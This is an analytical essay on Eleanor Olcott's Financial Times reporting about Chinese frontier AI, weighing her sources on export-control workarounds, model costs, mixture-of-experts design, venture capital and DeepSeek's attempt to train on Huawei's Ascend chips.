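# Eleanor Olcott's Financial Times reporting on Chinese frontier AI

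## Who Eleanor Olcott is and how her reporting is sourced

Eleanor Olcott covers Chinese technology from Beijing for the Financial Times (FT), a London-based daily business newspaper. Her stories on artificial intelligence follow Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as they try to match the most capable American models, which the industry calls frontier models. The companies include start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and 01.ai, and large internet groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American rules limit which chips they can buy.

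China's frontier AI companies seldom answer reporters' questions about their chips, hiring or dealings with officials, so reporters rely on anonymous sources. How far to trust a story depends a good deal on who those sources are and what they could have known.

### Career and main stories

Olcott joined the FT from TS Lombard, a London financial research firm, where she was a China policy analyst. Talking Biz News, which covers the business press, announced her hiring and listed earlier work at the BBC, Sky News, the newspaper publisher Trinity Mirror and the Japan Society, and an internship at The Economist. She was to start in London and then join the FT's Asia team, covering chips, consumer technology and regulation. According to *Eleanor Olcott*, a biography on the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business (CKGSB) website, she spent time in Hong Kong and Taiwan before Beijing. She studied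 at Cambridge and at Schwarzman College, a graduate college of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The World Economic Forum's *Eleanor Olcott*, an undated profile with a 2026 copyright line, still lists her as China technology correspondent in Beijing.

Her main stories on AI, with one on start-up funding that bears on it, are these:

- 12 September 2024, with Wang Xueqiao: the collapse of venture capital in China.
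- 19 October 2024, alone: how Chinese AI companies cut the cost of their models.
- 19 November 2024, alone: Chinese technology groups recruit AI staff in Silicon Valley.
- 14 August 2025, with Zijing Wu: Olcott and Wu (2025), in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, on DeepSeek's trial of Ascend, the AI chips of the Chinese company Huawei.

This is a selection. The latest AI story found under her byline dates from December 2025, and none from 2026 has turned up.

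Other FT reporters cover the same subject as Olcott, and their work is easily mistaken for hers. Zijing Wu, her co-author on the DeepSeek story, has the sole byline on *China’s genius plan to win the AI race is already paying off* (2026) and *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*. *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia* ends with the line "Additional reporting by Eleanor Olcott in Taipei", which means that she gave material to a story others wrote, but readers can't tell which material. Colleagues have also contributed to Olcott's stories, including Ryan McMorrow in Beijing to the one on venture capital and Cristina Criddle in San Francisco to the one on costs.

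### The terms her stories depend on

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to build and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, makes the standard chips, which AI developers either buy or rent time on in data centres. Rental prices give outsiders a rough idea of how scarce compute is. According to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, which draws on an FT report, Chinese data centres charged $6 an hour for a server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, while the same server cost about $10 in the United States. The US had restricted sales of the A100 to China, but the chips were still getting through, at least in numbers large enough to rent out by the server. The hourly price does not show whether a company could find thousands of them in one place, which it would need to build a large model.

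The restriction on the A100 is one of the US export controls that have limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022 and have been revised since. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. The controls leave gaps because Chinese companies can use chips that never enter China. In November 2024 Olcott reported that nothing stopped the US-based units of Chinese groups from using high-end chips in American data centres, although the Department of Commerce had proposed that January that cloud providers verify the identity of customers who train AI models. A year later, an FT story reprinted in The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) described a similar route through data centres abroad. China limits this route by barring technology groups from moving private data out of the country,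 so they have to customise models on a Chinese client's own data within China.

Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, using large amounts of data. Developers start with a long general stage, pre-training, and then tune the result for particular uses. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, such as a chatbot's reply. Training and inference make different demands on chips, and that difference is central to much of the reporting on Huawei. *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia* reports that most of the companies it covers were considering continuing to train on the Nvidia chips they already had while using Chinese processors for inference. One executive quoted in the article estimated that switching to Huawei would disrupt AI development for about three months.

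Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and companies measure and price model use by the million tokens. One price in Olcott's cost story was 14 cents per million, or about a seventieth of a cent for a 1,000-token answer. Harder queries use more tokens, so an answer can still be expensive when the price per token is low. Tokens have become more important since she wrote that story. Caixin Global's *The AI Token Takeover in China* (2026) reports that coding tools and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, have raised demand for tokens far faster than many executives expected, and that the industry has begun to treat tokens as a key gauge of competitiveness.

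An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. People often call such models open source. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from a Berlin institute that studies China, treats "open weight" as the more accurate name, which it is, because a developer can release the weights and still keep the training data private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their best models closed. Many Chinese companies have opened theirs, according to MERICS, hoping to attract researchers and developers around the world. Anyone with enough compute can test how well an open-weight model performs, but the downloaded files do not reveal what the training cost or which chips the developer tried first and gave up on, so someone has to learn that from people who were there.

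### What her sources can establish

Olcott's entry for the Society of Publishers in Asia's 2025 regional journalism awards consists of five articles from the second half of 2024 (Olcott, 2024). Three are the hiring, cost and venture capital stories. The other two are unrelated to AI but show how she works on location.

Most of the hiring story relies on anonymous sources. Three people "familiar with the matter" told Olcott that Alibaba was recruiting an AI team in Sunnyvale, California, and had approached people who had worked at OpenAI and the biggest American technology groups. Two told her that executives at Meituan, a food delivery company, had grown alarmed that it was falling behind on AI. For some details, such as what Meituan's new AI team was exploring, she relied on one person. "Familiar with the matter" could describe an employee, an investor or a job candidate, and the reader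 cannot know which. Three sources also provide less corroboration than they seem to if they all heard the same thing from one colleague. Olcott and her editors can check for this, but readers have to trust that they did.

How much an unnamed source can establish depends on what they saw. A former OpenAI researcher described a bombardment of messages from Chinese companies, some offering work and others fishing for information about OpenAI. The researcher knows which messages they received, but not how many colleagues received similar ones. The alarm at Meituan is harder to establish because it is a claim about what executives were thinking. Unless the two sources heard it from the executives themselves, they inferred it, perhaps reasonably, from how the company behaved.

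Sources sometimes ask for anonymity for ordinary reasons. For the venture capital story, the FT interviewed 11 fund executives along with academics and entrepreneurs. Most asked not to be named because they had no authority to speak for their investors.

Olcott's account of Alibaba's recruiting is better supported than her account of Meituan's alarm, because she could also cite job advertisements. Alibaba had advertised on LinkedIn for an applied scientist, a machine-learning engineer and a product marketing manager in the US, and readers could have looked for the listings at the time. The advertisements are good evidence that Alibaba wanted to fill these posts, but they don't show that it filled them or hired anyone from OpenAI. Olcott also used the LinkedIn profile of Wu Yuxin, a co-founder of Moonshot AI, to place him in San Francisco. The profile is enough to support a claim about where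 he works, provided he kept it up to date.

An Alibaba recruiter emailed technology workers in the US that the company planned to spin off the Californian team as a separate start-up. Olcott attributed this to two people and did not write that she had read the email. If they described it correctly, we know what the recruiter told candidates. But a recruiter may not know the company's plans, and has good reason to make a job sound like an early place in a start-up, so I would not take the email as proof that Alibaba had decided on a spin-off.

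Alibaba, Meituan, ByteDance and Moonshot did not respond to her. Their silence does not confirm her reporting, though each had a chance to object before publication. On this evidence, Chinese groups were clearly recruiting in California in the autumn of 2024, but their motives and success are much less certain.

The cost story, by contrast, relies mainly on a named source with a commercial interest. Lee Kai-Fu, the former head of Google China, runs 01.ai, which was selling a model called Yi-Lightning. Because Lee is named, readers can see his interest and return to his figures later. He told Olcott that Yi-Lightning had cost $3mn to pre-train. She gave no chip count or outside estimate to test the figure against, and it excludes whatever 01.ai spent on tuning the model afterwards. The $3mn may well be right, but the interview establishes only that Lee gave that number to a newspaper when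 low cost was his company's selling point.

Other figures in the story depend less on Lee's word. A customer can check a price per token against a bill, although a company in a price war may charge less than it spends. For quality, Olcott cited a ranking from researchers at UC Berkeley SkyLab and LMSYS, who have users score different models' answers. Lee is also a weak source on companies other than 01.ai. The story offers explanations of how DeepSeek lowered its prices, but Olcott quoted nobody from the company.

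The August 2025 DeepSeek story relies on unnamed sources. Three people told Olcott and Wu that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Huawei's chips. Only one told them that trouble with those chips was the main reason for the new model's delay, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*. The cause of the delay needed more support than the delay itself, because a source could know about the delay without knowing the reason, but it had less. Other outlets quickly picked up the story, including Ars Technica, which reprinted it, and Semafor, in *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), but their coverage relies on the FT's sources.

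Olcott's reporting also draws on site visits. In September 2024 she and two colleagues reported that the accounting firm PwC had stopped work on a training campus on the island of Hainan. The FT visited and found the shells of three buildings. A man working on a nearby road said the builders had left at the end of July. He also guessed, plausibly, that this had to do with Evergrande, the bankrupt property group whose audits had brought PwC's Chinese firm a fine and a six-month ban.

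Her column on the clothing factories of Panyu, in Guangzhou, shows another limit. She visited eight factories that supply the fashion company Shein, and the most advanced technology she saw was an electronic clothesline. This is good evidence against quick automation in those eight workshops, but only suggestive about Chinese industry as a whole. The district was silent when she arrived at midday because the workers were napping, though a hastier visitor might have taken the silence for a slump.

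Reporters can learn less about AI models from site visits. In Suzhou, Olcott and Wang could see dust in the empty offices of a science park, but a data centre looks much the same from the road whether its chips are busy or idle, and no visitor can see a training run fail. The park was one example of a wider decline in start-ups, which they measured using counts from IT Juzi, a Chinese data provider. Those counts cover companies with venture capital backing and some others in fields that such investors favour. The FT updated its chart after publication to make clear that the counts do not cover all new companies in China.

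## How Chinese labs cut costs with fewer advanced chips

Olcott has reported that Chinese AI companies dealt with the export controls partly by finding other routes to restricted chips and partly by getting by with fewer. A lab that can rent or smuggle chips is less short of them than the rules imply, so its ability to manage with fewer is less remarkable.

### Routes to restricted chips

On 8 March 2023, five months after the controls began, Olcott, Qianer Liu and Demetri Sevastopulo reported that companies Washington had blacklisted in 2019 could still get Nvidia's A100 chips or other banned parts. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*, iFlytek, a state-backed voice recognition company, was renting time on A100s, and SenseTime, a facial recognition company, had bought banned components through intermediaries. Two staff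 members with direct knowledge described the rentals, and three senior employees described the purchases.

The story also reported that AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company founded by former Nvidia and AliCloud employees, charged $10 an hour for eight A100s, or $1.25 a chip. According to the summary *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips*, an executive at a Shenzhen cloud provider said many customers had approached it through shell companies. The summary also includes SenseTime's reply that it complies with international trade standards.

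*Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that renting was hard to stop because the controls did not cover cloud services. It adds that the reporting did not show that the cloud provider was outside China. If the chips were in Shanghai, someone had already imported them, perhaps lawfully before October 2022, and a rule on foreign cloud providers would not have covered them. In CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, William Reinsch and Margot Putnam used the iFlytek case to set out Washington's options, from waiting to requiring licences for some or all cloud customers. They thought rules based on the customer's identity were the most practical, though companies could keep changing their names to stay off a list.

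The Californian teams that Olcott described in November 2024 had a simpler route to advanced chips, because the controls still let them use American data centres. ByteDance had the most established presence there. Some of its Californian researchers worked on Doubao, its large language model, with colleagues in China and Singapore, and reported to Zhu Wenjia, who was mostly in Beijing. So people building a leading Chinese model could lawfully use chips that their Beijing colleagues couldn't buy, though Olcott did not report that they trained Doubao on them.

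By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asia, according to two people quoted in an FT story reprinted by The Irish Times. They leased data centres from non-Chinese owners, which was legal because President Trump had scrapped a Biden-era rule designed to prevent this. DeepSeek still trained in China, where it had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the bans.

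Other chips arrived illegally. The FT reported in July 2025 that smugglers had brought at least $1bn of Nvidia chips into China in three months, though it is unclear whether Olcott worked on that story. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025), the FT based its report on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, converts the $1bn into about 24,000 chips. It estimates that all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or roughly a third of China's total compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is discovered.

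### The price war of 2024

Olcott reported in October 2024 that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had cut the price of inference by more than 90%. Her story calls these cuts in "costs", but the figure measures what customers pay, so it combines savings from engineering with thinner margins, in unknown proportions. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an analysis from Stanford, traces the price war to the release of DeepSeek's V2 model that summer.

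Lee Kai-Fu gave Olcott a more technical explanation for 01.ai's prices. The company had trained Yi-Lightning on less data, which takes less compute, and had tuned its hardware. To compensate, it worked on data quality, scanning books and collecting articles that are on the messaging app WeChat but not on the open web. Engineers then labelled and ranked the data, work that Lee called "thankless gruntwork" and that costs less in China.

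Olcott reported that Yi-Lightning cost 14 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $4.40, about 31 times as much. Of the available comparisons, this is the most favorable to 01.ai, because GPT-4o was a much larger model. OpenAI's small model cost 26 cents, so Yi-Lightning was a little over half its price. Lee himself claimed only that developers would pay "five to 10 times less". The comparison with GPT-4o still has some basis, since Yi-Lightning had just put 01.ai joint third among model companies in a ranking by users, behind OpenAI and Google.

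Olcott called the smaller model "GPT o1-mini", which looks like a slip for GPT-4o mini. At the time, OpenAI charged 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens for GPT-4o mini, or 26 cents per million tokens for a mix of three parts input to one part output. The same mix cost $4.38 for GPT-4o, priced at $2.50 and $10. It cost more, $5.25, for o1-mini, a reasoning model priced at $3 and $12.

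### How mixture of experts saves compute

Olcott reported that 01.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Stepfun had all adopted a "model-of-expert" approach, first popularised by US researchers. The usual name is mixture of experts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and in an ordinary, "dense" model all the parameters in a layer take part in the calculation for every token. In a mixture of experts, designers replace the largest block of many layers with a set of smaller networks, the experts. The layer then handles a token in four steps:

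1. A small network called the router takes the token's vector x, the list of numbers that represents it at that point, and computes a score for each expert.
2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. Each expert it keeps transforms x into a new vector, Eᵢ(x).
4. The layer adds up the results, weighting each by a number gᵢ based on its score, so that the output is y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

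DeepSeek's version adds a few shared experts that process every token. Its V3 model has 671bn parameters and uses 37bn of them per token, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Most of the computation grows with the number of parameters in use, so a dense model of V3's full size would need about 18 times as much computation per token. The dense model would probably also be better, so the saving at equal quality is smaller than 18-fold.

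The mixture-of-experts method saves little memory. The next token may require any of the experts, so all 671bn parameters have to stay loaded in memory across many chips, and sending tokens between the chips takes time.

Olcott described the approach as combining "many neural networks trained on industry-specific data". That is wrong for the models she named, as far as their designs are documented. Developers normally train the router and the experts together on the same mixed text. Each expert improves on the tokens it receives, and the router learns which experts do well on which tokens. The experts come to specialise without anyone assigning them subjects, and their specialities need not follow industries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later model, describes a design in which the first few layers assign tokens to experts by a fixed rule based on each token's identity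 number, so the experts in those layers cannot specialise in a field such as finance.

DeepSeek does train subject specialists at a later stage, but these are complete models. For V4, it trained separate models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all, which is distillation within one company. Olcott was right that mixtures of experts are harder to train. If the router sends most of the work to a few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle, so DeepSeek adds corrections to spread the work evenly.

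### DeepSeek and the $5.6mn figure

DeepSeek was one of several companies in the October story. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, began buying Nvidia chips as early as 2021, and started DeepSeek as a side project in 2023. Olcott and Wu (2025) profiled the company on 24 January 2025 in *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley*. On 27 January, Nvidia lost $589bn in market value as investors reacted to the idea that a small Chinese company had matched leading American models for less than $6mn.

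In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek estimated the cost of training V3 by multiplying the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for China as a slower version of the H100.

| Stage of training V3 | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8tn tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328mn |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238mn |
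| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010mn |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576mn |

With 2,048 chips, the pre-training would take 54 days, which agrees with DeepSeek's "less than two months". General formulas for training costs in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of this design, so DeepSeek's reported hours are also plausible. The formulas give a cost of $2.9mn, which differs from DeepSeek's figure mostly because they assume a different hourly price.

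By this measure, the $3mn 01.ai spent on Yi-Lightning is unsurprising. At $2 an hour, it would buy 1.5 million chip hours, a little over half the number used to pre-train V3.

DeepSeek said the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips themselves. Mok estimates that the 10,000 A100s DeepSeek reportedly bought cost close to $80mn. He adds $50mn for 50,000 H800s, which is surely too low because it works out at $1,000 each, about an eighth of his figure for the older A100.

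The trial runs can be large. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an American open model, describes testing four settings for one stage of post-training, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That comes to almost 37,000 chip hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training. A figure for the final run alone would leave out most of those hours.

The $5.6mn figure still holds as the marginal cost of one successful run, but people wrongly compared it with the price of American data centres. An FT analysis of February 2025, reprinted as The Irish Times' *The global AI race*, warned that the figure excluded infrastructure and earlier runs, but it described the figure as the cost of the final training step for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The figure actually comes from the December report on V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, so it includes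 none of R1's own training.

A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, about 11 times V3's total, and performed comparably or worse. Llama also uses about 11 times as many parameters per token (405bn against 37bn), and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so mixture of experts could account for nearly all of the gap. In that case, the rest of DeepSeek's engineering, such as calculating with less precise numbers, mainly made up for slower chips.

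### DeepSeek V4 and the argument from scarcity

The FT's analysts suggested that the export controls may have contributed to DeepSeek's success by forcing it to get more out of weaker chips. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, had already made a similar case about Tencent, which ran its Hunyuan-Large model on Nvidia's H20s. They argued that efficiency gains had eroded the lead the controls were meant to protect.

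DeepSeek released a more recent model, V4, in April 2026. Its larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6tn parameters and uses 49bn of them per token, about 3% of the total, compared with 5.5% for V3. The main savings are in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, a model stores an entry for every earlier token in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. Some of V4's layers merge the entries for each short run of tokens into one, then consult only the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge much longer runs and consult all the merged entries. V4 leaves the entries for the most recent tokens uncompressed because those tokens usually matter most.

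According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs for a text of one million tokens. These reductions are specific to long texts, such as the records of agents working through many steps. For a short question, V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2, because attention takes little computation and more parameters act on each token.

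DeepSeek also reduced the time that chips spend waiting for one another. V4 processes its experts in small waves, so that some calculate while others exchange data, which made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster in general use. DeepSeek tested the scheme on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. It calculates that each gigabyte per second of connection speed can support 6.1tn operations per second, and that faster links beyond that ratio bring little benefit. Slow connections between chips give engineers a reason to work on this, so scarcity may well have influenced which problems DeepSeek chose. DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, with a model that uses only 8bn parameters per token while reading a prompt and 16bn while writing the answer.

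These savings did not make V4 cheaper to train than V3, evidently because DeepSeek used them to train a bigger model. Training compute grows roughly with active parameters times tokens, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33tn tokens, so its pre-training took about three times as much compute as V3's. That would cost something like $16mn at the old hourly rate, assuming equally productive chips.

American labs can use the same methods to save compute, and this is the main weakness in the argument from scarcity. Mok cites DeepSeek's acknowledgement that it had a fourfold disadvantage in compute. If DeepSeek doubled what it got from each chip and kept the method secret, the disadvantage would shrink to twofold, but it would return to fourfold once a rival copied the method. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail. Labs with plenty of chips also want to save compute because it costs them money.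 OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss is also a mixture of experts and uses about 5bn of its 120bn parameters per token, a share close to that of DeepSeek's V3.

Better hardware multiplies the gains. NVIDIA reports that one of its newest systems, the GB200 NVL72, runs V4-Pro with 30 times the performance per watt of the older H200. NVIDIA is describing its own product, but even a much smaller advantage would matter. Liang has said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money.

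DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens at release, about a seventh of Anthropic's $25, according to *Where has Chinese AI gone* (2026), citing Fortune. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that two comparable Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1, were cheaper still. In a footnote to its announcement, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), DeepSeek attributed the higher price to a shortage of high-end compute, which limited how much V4-Pro it could serve. It expected to cut the price significantly once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume.

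## The state's role, from venture capital to DeepSeek's Huawei trial

The Chinese state influences AI companies partly through the money they can raise and partly through the chips they use. Olcott reported on the money first, in a 2024 investigation of venture capital. The investigation helps to explain why DeepSeek was so unusual, although it is not about AI.

### Venture capital on the state's terms

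Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. In September 2024, Olcott and Wang Xueqiao reported that this arrangement had broken down in China. American investors had largely pulled out, leaving the funds dependent on local governments and other state bodies, which wanted explanations for losses.

Three fund executives, out of 11 executives the FT interviewed, estimated that state-run funds now supplied about 80% of the capital in the market. The story doesn't make clear whether they meant money raised or money invested. They would probably notice if the figure were badly wrong, but they could also have been repeating the same industry number.

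The evidence on contract terms is more direct because it comes from people who set them. Many Chinese start-ups had sold shares with a promise to buy them back if the company failed to list on a stock exchange by a certain date. Funds seldom enforced the promise while their successful investments covered their losses. By 2024 they were going to court. Shenzhen Capital Group, a leading state-owned fund, had filed 41 lawsuits since the start of 2023, most of them over shares that companies had not bought back.

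Two executives at funds financed mainly by local governments told the FT that founders in new deals had to take personal liability for the buy-back. One executive required founders to pledge their house and car, and had turned away a profitable, growing company because its founder refused. Another state-run fund had started checking founders' bank deposits and property. State investors were in turn asking some fund managers to guarantee returns of 6% to 8% a year.

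Terms like these make an investment much like a loan. A founder who could lose their home has good reason to avoid research that will probably fail, which is the kind venture capital is supposed to pay for. But a handful of funds is too small a sample to show how common the terms were.

The story's best-known number, which is also its weakest, comes from the data provider IT Juzi. It counted 51,302 companies started by Chinese founders in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023, a fall of almost 98%. Six days after publication, *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (Xu, 2024) reported that IT Juzi's own founder was among those disputing the data's accuracy. Glenn Luk, an investment specialist, argued more specifically that a list limited to start-ups with institutional backing, over a particular period, cannot show how many companies people founded. Abt's blog post *A New Peak of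 Disinformation*, which accuses the FT of lying, relays Luk's point and quotes Olcott's defence on X. She called IT Juzi "China's leading data provider on startups" and wrote that it tracked nearly every field in which a venture capitalist would invest.

Both could be right, since a database can cover every field that interests investors and still miss most new companies. The FT later conceded Luk's point about scope by noting that the counts do not cover all new companies.

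The note does not address timing. If a company enters the database mainly when it raises money or attracts attention, the most recent years will always appear to have the fewest new companies. A company founded in 2018 had more than five years to be noticed by September 2024, while one founded in December 2023 had nine months. I infer this from how the FT described the data, and I have not seen it documented as a fault in IT Juzi's records. The count for 2018 as it stood in 2019 would show how large the effect is.

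So the true fall was probably smaller than 98%, but there surely was one. IT Juzi's funding figures, which don't depend on spotting new companies, show a 60% drop for biotech and pharmaceutical start-ups between 2021 and 2023. Source Code Capital, an early investor in ByteDance, let go 50 of its 150 staff. Groenewegen-Lau notes in *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model* that venture capital investment in China had fallen below Europe's.

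DeepSeek avoided all this because it did not need the money. It belonged to High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, and sought no outside investment until 2026. Company filings cited in the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks* show that Liang controlled 89.5% of DeepSeek. He had promised nobody a stock market listing and no fund could claim his house, so he could spend on research for years without a serious product. Groenewegen-Lau is right that DeepSeek's success therefore reveals little about the health of the system around it. But Alibaba and ByteDance can also pay for models out of their own revenue, so the decline of venture capital may have hurt frontier AI less than it hurt biotech.

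### The failed training run of 2025

DeepSeek did without investors, but officials still tried to influence its choice of chips. Olcott and Wu reported in August 2025 that authorities had encouraged the company to adopt Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1 that January. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek tried to train R2, its next reasoning model, on Ascend but ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei had engineers on site, but the team still could not complete a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, and the launch slipped from May.

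The word "encouraged" leaves open how much choice DeepSeek had, so retellings can easily turn it into an order. The Decoder's summary keeps the verb but attributes the encouragement to "regulators", whom a company may find hard to refuse. It then describes the switch as a plan that ran into trouble. Someone relying on that summary could easily write that Beijing told DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. The summary also omits that the FT had only one source for the main cause of the delay.

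Officials seem to have encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips rather than ordered it to, since DeepSeek returned to Nvidia for the work they had wanted to move. DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to try Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that each company has what the other lacks, since DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs and Huawei has no frontier lab to prove its chips.

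Some further support for the failed run appeared in April 2026, when ChinaTalk wrote that pressure to show what Chinese chips could do had "probably" led to a failed run that delayed V4 by months. This was ChinaTalk's own inference, but the article also included a translated report by Zhou Xinyu of 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, who had talked to people inside or close to DeepSeek. Zhou reported a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025 and linked V4's delay to the move from Nvidia to Ascend. One insider recalled that DeepSeek was "facing the problem of re-adapting to chips" at the time.

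36Kr's report is partly independent evidence. It did its own interviews, but its insiders are all unnamed, so some may also have talked to the FT, and they had had eight months to read the FT's version. The insider's account is also less tidy, with disagreements over the direction of training and demands from Liang that staff found hard to carry out. I would now treat the failure as well supported. The claim that Huawei's chips were the main cause is plausible but still thinly sourced.

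### Why training is harder on chips than inference

Industry sources told the FT that Chinese chips trailed Nvidia's in stability, connectivity and software. Training demands more of all three than inference does, and DeepSeek's account of building V4 helps explain why.

To serve a finished model, a company can load separate copies onto separate groups of chips. Chips within a group exchange data, but each group can serve its own users independently. In training, all the chips work on one model. Each chip processes part of a batch of text, calculates how the parameters should change, and shares those corrections, called gradients, before the next step. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, batches for V4-Pro reached 94.4mn tokens. At that size, its 33tn training tokens make about 350,000 steps, and slow connections can delay every step. DeepSeek rounded the experts' gradients to 16 bits, which halved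 the data it had to send.

Errors also last longer in training, because a faulty calculation changes the parameters that every later step builds on. During inference, it spoils only one answer. While training V4, DeepSeek had repeated "loss spikes", sudden jumps in the model's error. Going back to an earlier saved version helped only for a time. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It capped some of these values. When a spike occurred, it also went back a short way and temporarily chose experts using slightly older parameters, which slowed training by about 20% during that period.

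Spikes like these can occur on any make of chip, but engineers working with an unfamiliar one first have to find out whether the model, the software or the hardware is causing them. DeepSeek made this easier by writing software that gives identical results, down to the last bit, each time it repeats a calculation. Writing such software takes work because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

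Most of the difficulty was in the backward pass, the part of training that calculates the gradients by working back through the layers. Inference has no backward pass, so a chip can serve models even if nobody has yet written good software for this step.

Hardware also fails often in large clusters. If a chip fails while a model is generating text, DeepSeek can resume the affected request from a log of the tokens produced so far. If a chip fails during a training step, the other chips have to wait because they need its gradients.

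### Which chips trained V4

Reports conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors. ChinaTalk wrote that DeepSeek had still trained the model on Nvidia chips, although its introduction says only that V4 "probably" relied on them. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* cites a Reuters report that Huawei claimed a role in training V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips.

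DeepSeek's technical report does not support Fortune's account. Its sections on training give details such as batch sizes and learning rates but name no chipmaker. The report mentions Huawei's Ascend chips in a test of V4's scheme for processing experts in waves, where the speed gains given are for inference and for "rollouts", the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning so that it can learn from their scores. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek announced that it had optimised V4 for inference on the Ascend 950PR, and Fortune may have mistaken this for training.

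The technical details suggest that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek published its code for the expert layers in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. It also adjusted its own programming tools to match the output of Nvidia's, and one of its attention routines uses a feature of Nvidia's chips. V4's training relied on FP8, a compact number format. The Decoder reports that Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, did not support FP8 natively. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 systems were not due to ship in volume until after V4's release.

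DeepSeek therefore very probably used Nvidia chips for most of V4's pre-training, as one would expect from the FT's 2025 story. Huawei may still have helped with Flash, perhaps in a later stage, but the technical report neither confirms this nor rules it out.

Other engineers have since trained V4 further on Ascend. In June 2026, James, citing the Shenzhen government, reported that a team had adjusted all of V4-Pro's parameters on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on post-training the V4 models on the same type of chip, describes rewriting the slowest attention and normalisation routines and checking that training stayed stable.

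So Ascend can now handle the backward pass of a very large model. But post-training uses much less compute than pre-training, and accounted for less than 0.2% of the chip hours DeepSeek reported for V3. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported the result as an advance but noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

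DeepSeek has kept working with Huawei. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its main software libraries. In December it published the inference code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

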